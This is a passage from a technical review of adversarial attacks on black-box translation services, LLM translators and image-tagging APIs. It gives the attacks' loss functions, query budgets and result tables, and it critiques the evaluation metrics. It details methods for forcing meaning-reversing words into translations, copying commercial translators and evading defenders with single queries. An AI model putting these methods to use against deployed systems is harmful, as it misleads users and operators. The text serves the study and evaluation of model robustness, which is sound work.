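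Cheng and colleagues therefore chose aims that many different outputs can satisfy. One aim is to produce an output that shares no words with the original output, and the other is to produce one that contains certain keywords in any position. Either aim divides all possible outputs into successes and failures, which makes the problem two-class again. In their example, an English sentence says that a policeman helps protesters. If the attack forces just one word, the German verb for "arrested", into the translation, the meaning is reversed.

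The attack changes the input to minimise a loss. For the no-overlap aim, let $s_t$ be the original output word at position $t$, and $z_t^{(y)}$ the model's score for word $y$ at that position:

$$L_{\text{no overlap}} = \sum_{t} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

If the original word scores 5.0 and the best alternative 4.2, that position adds 0.8 to the loss. Once an alternative leads by the margin $\epsilon$, the position can't lower the loss any further, and the attack gains more by working on other words. The formula compares words position by position, so an output with the same words in a new order could also reach the minimum. For a keyword $k$, the loss is

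$$L_{\text{keyword}} = \min_{t} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\right\}$$

The minimum over $t$ lets the keyword appear wherever it fits most easily. With several keywords, the attack sums their losses and blocks any position that already holds a keyword. The attack requires the model's scores and gradients, so an attacker who sees only the translation would first need a local model.

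TDOA and CEMA need only the finished translations, which they cluster together with the source texts. With invented sentences, the outcome might be:

| Source text | Translation | Coarse class |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed today | Le magasin est fermé aujourd'hui | 1 |
| The store opens at nine | La boutique ouvre à neuf heures | 1 |
| The train was late again | Le train était encore en retard | 2 |
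| Our flight left on time | Notre vol est parti à l'heure | 2 |
| The soup was too salty | La soupe était trop salée | 3 |
| We ordered fresh bread | Nous avons commandé du pain frais | 3 |

The surrogate learns to sort English sentences into these three classes, and the attack then changes words until a sentence leaves its class.

It's doubtful how much the translations add to the clusters. An emotion tagger's answer can contain information that is hard to read from the text's embedding, whereas a good translation has the same meaning as its source. If a multilingual embedding gave both the same vector, the squared distance between two joined vectors would be

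$$\lVert E_i - E_j \rVert^2 = 2\,\lVert E_i^{\text{text}} - E_j^{\text{text}} \rVert^2$$

Doubling every squared distance doesn't change which clusters are best, so clustering the source texts alone would give the same classes without any queries. Real embeddings and translators don't fit this idealized case exactly, but the surrogate probably learns what the sentences are about and little about the translator's weaknesses. The attack can still find the words most important to the meaning, and a translator may mistranslate an unusual synonym for one of them.

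### BLEU, chrF and relative decrease

Researchers usually measure damage to a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples also occur in the reference. If $p_n$ is the matching share of sequences of $n$ words, $c$ the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right)\left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

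The first factor lowers the score of outputs that are too short. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, although many papers multiply it by 100.

BLEU counts synonyms as mismatches. If the reference is "The shop is closed today" and the output is "The store is closed today", the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 4/5, 2/4, 1/3 and 0/2. Their product is zero, so this correct translation gets a BLEU of 0 unless the program smooths zero counts. Scores for a whole test set pool the counts from many sentences, which avoids such extreme scores but still penalises synonyms.

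The chrF score compares sequences of characters, so "closed" and "closes" count as mostly alike. It combines precision $P$, the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use a version that gives more weight to recall:

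$$\text{chrF2} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

With a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, the score is 0.71. With the two values swapped, it is 0.54.

They also recommend reporting the relative decrease, because some languages are easier to translate and start from higher scores. For BLEU, this is RDBLEU:

$$\text{RDBLEU} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\text{BLEU}_{\text{before}} - \text{BLEU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{BLEU}_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

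If a translation's BLEU score falls from 0.40 to 0.24, its RDBLEU is 0.16/0.40 = 0.40, meaning it lost 40% of its score. The same fall of 0.16 from a starting score of 0.20 gives an RDBLEU of 0.80. RDchrF applies the same calculation to chrF scores.

RDBLEU counts a rise in BLEU as zero, which affects averages over sentences. Suppose harmless rewording raises half of the BLEU scores from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowers the other half from 0.40 to 0.30. The average BLEU stays at 0.40, but the average RDBLEU is 0.125.

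### TDOA on Google, Ali and Baidu Translate

Wang and colleagues tested TDOA on three commercial translation services with sentences from OPUS-100, a collection of translated sentence pairs. They compared it with PROTES, TransFool and Morpheus. TransFool searches for replacements that a language model considers similar in meaning, and Morpheus changes only the inflections of words, such as "goes" to "go". The table gives RDBLEU, with the average number of queries per text in brackets:

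| Language and service | PROTES | TransFool | Morpheus | TDOA, one try | TDOA, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Google | 0.20 (46) | 0.21 (18) | 0.15 (6) | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| French, Ali | 0.38 (35) | 0.24 (11) | 0.14 (5) | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| French, Baidu | 0.36 (41) | 0.23 (12) | 0.13 (5) | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Chinese, Google | 0.38 (57) | 0.41 (12) | 0.30 (6) | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Chinese, Ali | 0.64 (39) | 0.57 (8) | 0.45 (4) | 0.57 | 0.64 |
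| Chinese, Baidu | 0.68 (46) | 0.54 (8) | 0.42 (4) | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With five tries, TDOA reached an RDBLEU score of 0.64 on Ali's Chinese translations, the same as PROTES. The abstract by Wang and colleagues misreports this score as TDOA's largest improvement over earlier results. TDOA's largest lead over the best rival was 0.11, on Ali's French translations. On Baidu's Chinese translations, PROTES degraded the translations more, scoring 0.68 to TDOA's 0.60.

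On French, TDOA reduced translation quality more than every competing attack, using one query per text. On Chinese, it tied with TransFool on two services and fell behind PROTES on two. This is still a strong result for so few queries, even counting the set-up queries for the auxiliary texts. PROTES also changed the source much more, with similarities of 0.67 to 0.71, compared with 0.87 to 0.88 for TDOA. RDchrF is within 0.03 of RDBLEU in every test, so the choice of measure matters little here.

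Five tries added only 0.03 to 0.08. If each figure uses the worst of the five translations, part of this gain comes from choosing the lowest of several varying scores. An attacker also can't calculate RDBLEU without a reference translation, so they would have to compare each result with the service's translation of the original.

In the classification tests, TDOA stops once similarity falls to a threshold of 0.94, but average similarity in the translation tests is 0.86 to 0.88. Either Wang and colleagues used a looser threshold for translation, or the sentences were so short that one replacement often lowered similarity far below the threshold.

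### CEMA on translations, summaries and images

To test CEMA on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, Wang and colleagues asked each model to translate a text into French and Chinese and to classify it. They report the BLEU score after the attack, so a lower score means more damage. The control is random deletion of letters, as in the classification results.

| Texts and victim | French, random deletion | French, CEMA | Chinese, random deletion | Chinese, CEMA |
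|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, ChatGPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Tweets, Claude 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Film reviews, ChatGPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Film reviews, Claude 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

The scores before the attack are missing. The tweets and film reviews come from classification datasets without human translations, so the reference is presumably the victim model's own translation of the original text. If so, the starting score would be 1, and random deletion would lower it by 47% to 90% as much as CEMA does, coming closest on French translations of tweets. Resending the unchanged text would probably also score below 1, because the model's translations vary between runs.

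On commercial translation services, CEMA degraded translations of film reviews far more than competing attacks did. It lowered BLEU to 0.29 on Baidu's French translations and 0.15 on Ali's Chinese ones, compared with 0.51 and 0.59 for TransFool, the best competing attack. TransFool used about 24 queries per review on Baidu and 31 on Ali. For tweets, CEMA's lead was only 0.01 on Baidu (0.35 against 0.36) but larger on Ali (0.29 against 0.49).

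CEMA's advantage on two open translation models is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe an improvement of at least 0.05 BLEU over the second-best method. That holds on Opus-MT, where CEMA led by 0.10 and 0.05, but on T5-small with film reviews it led by only 0.01. With tweets on T5-small, Hot-trans, which changes characters using the translator's gradients, did better than CEMA, lowering BLEU to 0.19 compared with 0.23. CEMA kept its texts closer to the originals, with similarities of about 0.93 against 0.84 to 0.86 for Hot-trans.

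The number of attack methods matters more for translation than the number of auxiliary texts, as it does for classification. These are the average BLEU scores over the same four tests on the open models:

| Attack methods | Auxiliary texts | Average BLEU after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.34 |

CEMA did more damage with three attack methods and ten auxiliary texts than with one method and a hundred texts. All three methods can misspell words, which can disturb a translator regardless of what the surrogate has learned. Random deletion also works well without any surrogate, so misspellings probably explain much of CEMA's success on translation.

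Wang and colleagues extended the attack to summaries and generated images, using short captions of Pokémon pictures as inputs. Google Translate translated each caption, a DistilBART model summarised it, and Stable Diffusion V2 generated an image from it. After the attack, the translations had a BLEU score of 0.29. The summaries lost 47% of their ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The images lost 56% of their CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text.

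These figures show that the outputs changed a great deal, but there is no comparison with random edits or other attacks. A short caption is also an odd test for a summariser, because there is little to leave out. For the pictures, the score depends on which caption is used. If an edit turns "a green dragon" into "a grey dragon", a picture of a grey dragon is correct but matches the original caption less well. An image generator also produces different pictures from the same caption when its random seed changes, so the test needs fixed seeds or several pictures per caption.

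### Imitating the translation service

An attacker with a larger budget can copy the translator itself. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent ordinary sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models on the returned translations. For English to German, they sent about 4.5 million sentences. On a standard news test, each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU points (out of 100) of the original service. For example, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4.

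They estimate that the English-to-German data could cost as little as $10. Price therefore isn't always a barrier to making millions of queries, but that many requests are slow to send and easy for an operator to notice. If the attacker goes on to attack a million texts, 4.5 million set-up queries still average 4.5 per text, while TDOA's 50 set-up queries would be negligible.

In return, the attacker gets gradients and can aim for specific errors. Wallace and colleagues picked a word in the German translation and tried to turn it into its antonym by changing English words. The obvious trick would be to write the opposite word in English. To rule this out, they barred the attack from inserting the antonym's translation or its synonyms. They tried this on 200 sentences:

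| Service | Success on the copy | Share of successes that transfer | Success on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the other two. These rates are low next to TDOA's scores, but the goal is much harder than lowering BLEU. In one case, changing a temperature from 100°F to 102°F made Google's German translation give 22°C. Such an error would barely lower the BLEU score because nearly all the other words are correct.

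Training the copies on the services' outputs helped attacks transfer. Attacks on a model trained on public translations instead of those outputs transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks on the copy. This comparison separates the benefit of using the victim's outputs from the benefit of having a local translator. The tests of TDOA and CEMA don't separate the two for their surrogates.

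Imitation also suits an attacker who can send only one version of each text. Wallace and colleagues used their imitation models to find phrases that disrupt the translation of almost any sentence, so an attacker can search once and reuse the result on later texts. When they added one such phrase to English sentences, Systran's translations had a BLEU score of 5.5 against its original ones. Two random additions of the same length, tested separately, gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8. Another phrase made Bing omit the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 cases. The phrases are conspicuous nonsense. The results date from April 2020, when the researchers reported the weaknesses to the three companies.

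### Searching with the cross-entropy method

Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, query the translator directly and need no surrogate. They use the cross-entropy method, which statisticians developed to estimate the probability of rare events. Here the rare event is an altered sentence that stays close to the original but gets a bad translation. For source text $x$, altered text $x'$ and reference translation $y$, the attack maximises

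$$f(x') = \left[1 - \text{BLEU}(F(x'), y)\cdot \mathrm{Sem}(F(x'), y)\right]\cdot \mathrm{Sem}(x', x)$$

where $F$ is the translator and $\mathrm{Sem}$ a similarity in meaning. The bracket rewards damage to the translation, and the last factor rewards a source that keeps its meaning.

Each word starts with a list of substitutes that all have the same probability. The attack draws 100 versions of the sentence, scores them, and keeps the best 50. It then sets each substitute's probability to the share of kept versions that contain it. Suppose "shop" has the substitutes "store", "outlet" and "boutique", which appear in 5, 30 and 15 of the kept versions. Their probabilities change from one third each to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the attack tries "outlet" more often in the next round. After up to 50 rounds, the attack takes the most probable substitute for every word.

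This allows up to 5,000 versions per sentence, each of which needs a translation. The table shows English-to-Chinese results on the 100-point BLEU scale. The best rival in every row is HAA, which uses attention scores to help choose words.

| Translator and test set | BLEU before | Fall, cross-entropy attack | Fall, best rival | RDBLEU, cross-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART, set 1 | 31.4 | 17 | 14 | 0.54 |
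| T5, set 1 | 36.8 | 20 | 16 | 0.54 |
| mBART, set 2 | 27.1 | 17 | 16 | 0.63 |
| T5, set 2 | 31.1 | 16 | 17 | 0.51 |

The values in the last column are based on the assumption that the drops start from the listed scores. They are close to the 0.41 to 0.57 that TDOA reached on Chinese with one try, although the translators and sentences differ. Against two small language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, the cross-entropy attack lowered BLEU by about 15 to 16 points, roughly two points more than the next best attack.

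### When the translation should change

In one example that Ni and colleagues present as a success, the attack changes "General" to "Admiral" in a sentence about an 18th-century general, and the score falls by 19 BLEU points. But the two words mean different things, so a good translator should change the translation too. The fall measures a translator's mistakes only if the reference is still correct for the altered sentence.

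This objection is especially serious for TDOA, which pushes the source sentence out of its coarse class. In the toy example, a sentence about a shop might become one about a station. If the surrogate has learned what the sentences are about, the attack succeeds on the surrogate by changing the sentence's topic, which a correct translation should preserve.

Michel and colleagues propose a test that compares damage on the two sides. If $s_{\text{src}}$ is the similarity between the original and altered sources, and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ the relative decrease in the translation's score, an attack passes when

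$$s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$$

The translation's score must fall by a larger percentage than the source's similarity did. If the source similarity is 0.80, the translation must lose more than 20% of its score.

For TDOA and its rivals, the published similarities and RDchrF scores give these sums:

| Language and service | PROTES | TransFool | Morpheus | TDOA, one try | TDOA, rescaled |
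|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Google | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| French, Ali | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| French, Baidu | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Chinese, Google | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.97 |
| Chinese, Ali | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Chinese, Baidu | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.15 |

TDOA passes in every row, with the highest sum in each. But Michel and colleagues measured source similarity with chrF, whereas the TDOA figures are cosine similarities between T5 embeddings. Embedding models often give even unrelated sentences a fairly high cosine. An "attack" that replaced each source with an unrelated sentence would then pass easily, because the translation score would drop sharply while the measured similarity stayed fairly high.

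The last column shows how much this could matter by rescaling the similarities so that 0.7, an assumed cosine for unrelated sentences, becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. TDOA then passes clearly on Ali's and Baidu's Chinese translations, is at or near the limit in three tests, and fails on Google's French translations. Researchers could easily measure the true cosine for unrelated sentences by comparing random pairs from the test set.

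The experiments by Michel and colleagues are another reason for caution. They changed three words per sentence in translations into English from French, German and Czech, with full access to the translator's gradients. When they replaced words with near neighbours in the embedding space, the sums were between 0.91 and 0.98 in all twelve tests. Only swapping letters inside words passed every time, with sums of 1.03 to 1.10. TDOA's synonyms resemble the near neighbours, so its higher sums may be largely due to the more lenient measure of similarity. But chrF is too strict with synonyms, since changing "shop" to "store" lowers the score although the meaning stays the same. TDOA's true result probably lies between the values the two measures would give.

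For CEMA, the sums are between 1.58 and 1.78 on the two commercial services if the scores before the attack were 1. The random deletions on ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which lowered the score by 34% to 56%, would also pass with any source similarity above 0.66. Misspellings pass because people can still read the text. They expose a real weakness of translators, but finding them doesn't take a sophisticated method.

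Passing the test doesn't prove that a translation is wrong, because a correct translation with different words also lowers the score. Michel and colleagues had people rate the similarity of sentence pairs. These ratings had a correlation with chrF of 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, but with BLEU of only 0.42 and 0.36.

### Checking the class of the translation

A classifier can show whether a translation has changed in a way that matters to its reader. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) presents ACT, which tries, for example, to edit a favourable English review so that it stays favourable but its French translation becomes unfavourable. The classifier sorts all possible translations into a few classes, as the clusters do in TDOA, but it works on the translation and its classes have a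 known meaning.

ACT adapts existing word-replacement searches such as TextFooler and BAE. It queries the translator with each altered sentence, classifies the result and stops when two conditions hold:

$$\text{BLEU}(y, y') < 0.4, \qquad \max_{i \neq z} w'_i - w'_z > 2$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the translations before and after the change, $z$ is the correct class, and $w'_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$ on the new translation. The first condition requires a very different translation, and the second requires a confident change of class. If a classifier scores the French translation of a negative review 1.5 for positive and −1.0 for negative, the gap is 2.5 and the second condition holds.

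Both conditions guard against fooling the classifier instead of the translator. Sadrizadeh and colleagues show a bleak film review whose altered version gets a correct French translation that is still negative, but which the classifier calls positive. The translator made no mistake. In a better example, "entertaining" becomes "goofy", and the French translation uses a word that means "nasty". To reduce false successes, they measured the results with a second classifier that played no part in the attack:

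| Texts and target language | kNN | TransFool | ACT with TextFooler | ACT with BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), French | 9.0% | 10.2% | 40.2% | 38.1% |
| Film reviews (SST-2), German | 12.1% | 12.4% | 40.8% | 31.6% |
| Film reviews (MR), French | 8.8% | 10.6% | 36.4% | 31.6% |
| Film reviews (MR), German | 13.0% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| News, French | 2.0% | 3.3% | 22.8% | 7.6% |
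| News, German | 2.7% | 3.4% | 18.4% | 7.2% |

The older attacks changed the wording of many translations but rarely their class. In the clearest case, Seq2Sick, the French translations of MR reviews before and after the attack had a BLEU score of only 31 out of 100, but the class changed in 3.8% of cases. A large fall in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that a reader would get the wrong message, and this also applies to the scores of TDOA, CEMA and the cross-entropy attack.

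ACT's success rates also need correcting. French speakers judged the sentiment of 80 translations that counted as successes, and their labels matched the dataset's original labels for 71.3%. Taken literally, this means that most of the translations kept their sentiment and the attack fooled the classifier. But Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people mostly agreed with the classifier's new label, so the paper may misdescribe the figure. ACT's 40.2% success rate on the first set of French reviews falls to about 29% on their reading and about 12% on the literal one.

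ACT uses many queries per text, but its check would also work for attacks that send only one. Researchers could classify the source and the translation before and after a TDOA attack, and count only the texts where the translation changes class and the source does not. The only extra query would be to translate the original, and the check would exclude cases in which TDOA changed the source's meaning. A sentiment classifier would still miss an error like the wrong temperature, so finding those errors would take a person who reads both languages.

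## Image systems with unknown label lists or free-text answers

Researchers attacked image taggers with unknown label lists almost a decade before TDOA. Images give an attacker more freedom than text, because every pixel can change slightly, whereas most words have only a few usable synonyms. Attacks usually limit the change to each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 255, an $\epsilon$ of 16 lets a pixel value of 100 become anything from 84 to 116. A surrogate's gradients show how to change all the pixels at once, so many image attacks aim for one particular wrong answer. If the victim's labels are unknown, or its answer is a sentence, the attacker needs another way to specify that wrong answer.

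### Clarifai's unknown tags

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, without knowing its model or training data. Its tags differed from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the photo collection used to train their surrogate models. For each of 100 photos, they chose a wrong ImageNet category, used the surrogates to alter the photo to match it, and sent the result to Clarifai without making any test queries first.

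They made one set of images on a single surrogate, VGG-16, and another on a group of four. For the group, the attack minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, J_i(x^*)_{y^*}$$

where $J_i(x^*)_{y^*}$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the target category $y^*$ for the altered image $x^*$, and each weight $\alpha_i$ is 1/4. Liu and colleagues then judged Clarifai's tags by eye:

| Images made on | Tags unrelated to the photo | Tags close to the target |
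|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four surrogates | 76% | 18% |

An image of a pug, attacked with the target "sea lion", received the tags "sea seal", "ocean", "head", "sea" and "cute". Comparing strings would have missed this success, so people judged whether the tags matched the target, whereas TDOA uses clustering to match text. The attackers judged their own results, though, and tags such as "cute" fit many pictures. With 100 images, the 18% has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is still well above 2%.

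ResNet-152, an ImageNet model outside the group, assigned the exact target label to the same four-surrogate images in 38% of cases. The success rate on Clarifai was about half that, even though a near match counted as a success. The group's images also contained more noise than those from VGG-16, but this probably doesn't explain their advantage. When Liu and colleagues added more noise to single-surrogate images, the target labels still didn't transfer between ImageNet models.

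### Google Cloud Vision and the partial-information attack

Google Cloud Vision scores only its top labels, so a picture of skiers gets no score for "dog" at all. An attacker who wants that label can't see whether a small change to the picture has helped. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photo that the service already labels "dog":

1. Move every pixel of the dog photo towards the picture of the skiers, but only as far as "dog" stays among the returned labels.
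2. Send randomly altered copies of the result to estimate which changes raise the score for "dog", and take a step in that direction.
3. Repeat both steps until no pixel differs from the picture of the skiers by more than $\epsilon$.

The estimate in the second step is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, F(x + \sigma\delta_i)$$

where $F$ is the score of the target label, $\delta_i$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and $n$ is 50. Noise patterns that give a high score count for more, so their weighted average points roughly towards "dog". The attacker doesn't need the full label list, only one picture that already gets the desired label.

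On an ImageNet classifier that returned only its top label and that label's score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. At $2.40 per thousand queries, that costs about $119 per image. The label-only version took a median of 2.7 million queries. It replaces each score with a measure of how well the target label survives in 50 noisy copies of the image, so each step takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries instead of 50, which accounts for most of the increase.

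The evidence from Google Cloud Vision is a single picture of skiers. The service's top label for the altered picture was "Dog", with a score of 91%, but Ilyas and colleagues give no query count, and they allowed pixel changes twice as large as in the ImageNet tests. The service also still returned "Snow", "Winter" and "Ice", so the attack would not have helped someone who wanted to remove those labels.

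### Matching classes across two label lists

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, studied targeted transfer between models with no labels in common. Their attacker sends the victim ordinary photos from each surrogate class and counts the labels that come back. With invented numbers, the table of correspondences might look like this:

| 100 photos of | snake | large vehicle | fungus | other labels |
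|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizards | 72 | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| boats | 2 | 81 | 1 | 16 |
| fruit | 4 | 2 | 58 | 36 |

To make this victim output "snake", the attacker alters a picture until the surrogate classifies it as "lizard", the proxy class. The procedure needs only hard labels and reveals part of a hidden label list, but it can't target a label that never appears in the victim's outputs.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of aiming at the proxy. One changes the surrogate's final output. The other makes the surrogate's internal vectors look like those of the proxy class, by maximising

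$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} p\left(y_{\text{proxy}} \mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\right) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta) - f_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert}$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the surrogate's internal vector at layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers used, $\delta$ is the added noise, and $p$ is the probability that a small extra classifier assigns to the proxy class. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, rewards distance from the original image.

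The main tests used two sets of 15 broad classes, built from different ImageNet categories. In the easier test, both sets contained dogs, cats and vehicles of different kinds. In the harder one, all the dogs were on the surrogate's side and all the cats on the victim's. The table gives the share of images that received the target label, averaged over six victims:

| Test | Target label | Proxy class | Aim at output | Aim at internal vectors |
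|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | any dog | spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Easier | large vehicle | small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Easier | snake | lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Easier | beetle | spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Easier | large vehicle | boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Harder | large vehicle | train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Harder | spider | insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Harder | fungus | fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% |

Aiming at internal vectors works far better, probably because the surrogate's final boundaries separate classes that the victim doesn't have. But a strong match in the table of correspondences doesn't guarantee success. The victims often labelled boats as large vehicles, yet the boat proxy produced that label in only 2.1% of attacks, possibly because a victim with a closed list must give boats one of its labels, even if it relies on wheels and roads to recognise vehicles. The same attack still caused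 some error on 60% of images. Success also depends on the starting picture, as pictures of monkeys became "snake" 84% of the time, but pictures of clothing only 32%.

A larger test used ImageNet surrogates against victim models that sort photos into 365 kinds of place. For eight pairs whose two classes have essentially the same name, such as "fountain", the average success rate was 44%. For 12 pairs whose classes are related but don't share a name, it was 26%, ranging from 7% for "hot spring" (with "geyser" as the proxy) to 60% for "campsite" (with "mountain tent").

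The matching step can take many queries. For the place classifiers, Inkawhich and colleagues ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through one victim. But the pattern of matches hardly changed between victims trained on the same data, so an attacker could reuse it. Many matches are also easy to guess.

If the victim returns scores, the attacker can start a further search from the transferred image. With monkeys as the proxy for "mustelids", the family of weasels and otters, the success rate rose from 24% to 61% after 500 queries and 81% after 1,000. A search from the unaltered image reached 30% after 1,000 queries.

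### "Open-set" attacks

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, use "open-set attack" to mean any attack in which the victim's training data are unknown. The term does not imply an open label set, since the victim can still have a fixed list of labels and return a score for each.

The attack trains a noise generator on the surrogates, then uses the victim's scores to adjust only the generator's random input. It was tested in two versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. In one, the surrogates and the victim learned from different photos of the same classes. In the other, they learned from different classes. The attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of images in both versions, averaging 61 to 128 queries when the classes were the same and 104 to 137 when they differed. Different classes do little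 harm because the attack is untargeted, so it only has to change the victim's current label and doesn't need a matching class.

Feng and colleagues also attacked Imagga, a tagging service whose model recognises more than 3,000 types of object. They counted an attack as successful when none of the three highest-ranked original labels remained in the answer. This is stricter than accepting any change, but replacing "dog" with "puppy" would still count towards it. Their attack succeeded on 17 of 20 images, with an average of 76 queries and a median of 21. The best rival attack succeeded on 14. With so few images, the three-image lead is weak evidence that their attack is better.

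### Searching over surrogates instead of pixels

An image has thousands of pixels to adjust, but a group of 20 surrogates has only 20 weights. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, use this to reduce the number of queries. For a given set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the attack finds the altered image

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathcal{L}\left(f_i(x), y^*\right)$$

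within the pixel limit, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far surrogate $f_i$ is from giving the target label $y^*$. The attacker sends the image made with equal weights first. If it fails, the search raises one surrogate's weight slightly to make a second image and lowers it to make a third. It sends both, keeps the weights that bring the victim's scores closer to the target, and moves on to the next surrogate. SEP-Attack also varies the weights of its surrogates, but it draws them at random, whereas this search learns from the victim which surrogates to trust.

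| Victim | Targeted success | Average queries | Best earlier attack | Its average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 | 89.2% | 92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 | 95.2% | 76 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% | 1.8 | 92.9% | 86 |

These victims are favourable cases for the attack because they were trained on the same ImageNet labels as the surrogates, and the surrogates included models similar to each victim, such as VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19. On VGG-19, the image made with equal weights succeeded 54% of the time before any search.

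For victims that return only a label, Cai and colleagues run the search on a local model, save the images it produces, and send them in order to the real victim until one fools it. This fooled five of six victims almost every time, but on ViT-L/16, a transformer, the success rate rose from 18% to only 63%. Nineteen of the 20 surrogates are convolutional networks, which process images quite differently from transformers, so searching over weights can't make up for a poor choice of surrogates.

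On Google Cloud Vision, the attack succeeded on 91% of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries, compared with the tens of thousands that Ilyas and colleagues' partial-information attack typically needed on ImageNet. But that attack aimed for a particular label, while Cai and colleagues accepted any change in the top label. A change from "Dog" to "Dog Like Mammal", both of which the service returned for the altered image of skiers, would count as a success. The 91% therefore has the same weakness as counting a change from "Joy" to "Happy" as a success in text, and no one has published a version with related labels merged. The query count also excludes local computation, which took about 18 seconds per image on one graphics card with 20 surrogates.

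### One query per image

An attacker can also spread the search over many pictures, sending each one only once. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to build a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that causes errors on most images. No two queries are near copies, so a defender who looks for repeated images finds none.

The method draws small square patterns at random and repeats each one like tiles across a batch of new pictures. It ranks the patterns by the average error they cause, then draws the next patterns from a distribution shifted towards the best ones. On ImageNet, the tiles were only 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which leaves 27 numbers to find. A variant sends each picture twice, once with a test pattern added and once with it subtracted. The table shows the share of other, correctly classified pictures that the finished pattern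 fooled:

| Victim | One query per picture | Two queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

The figure of "one query per image" leaves out the set-up, in which each attack used 40,000 pictures. With the set-up queries included, the average is 41 queries per image if the attacker then alters 1,000 images, and it falls to 1.4 only at 100,000 images. Targeted patterns need far more queries. Willmott and colleagues needed 40 million to make ResNet-50 label 21% of pictures "ocarina". The two-query variant reached 44% to 52% for three targets after four million queries. The abstract gives 66% for this variant, which doesn't match the results table.

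The attack as published needs the victim's scores, but its ranking step could work with labels alone. If one pattern changes 12 labels in a batch of 50 and another changes 9, the attacker ranks the first higher. With an open label set, the attacker would count only changes of coarse class, so that switches between synonyms don't affect the ranking.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, use a looser version of the same idea. Since different images share some fragile directions, they train a noise generator on many earlier attacks and fine-tune it for each new image. Some of what the attacker learns about later images therefore comes from queries on earlier ones, much as text attacks reuse old queries through logistic regression.

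### Models that answer in sentences

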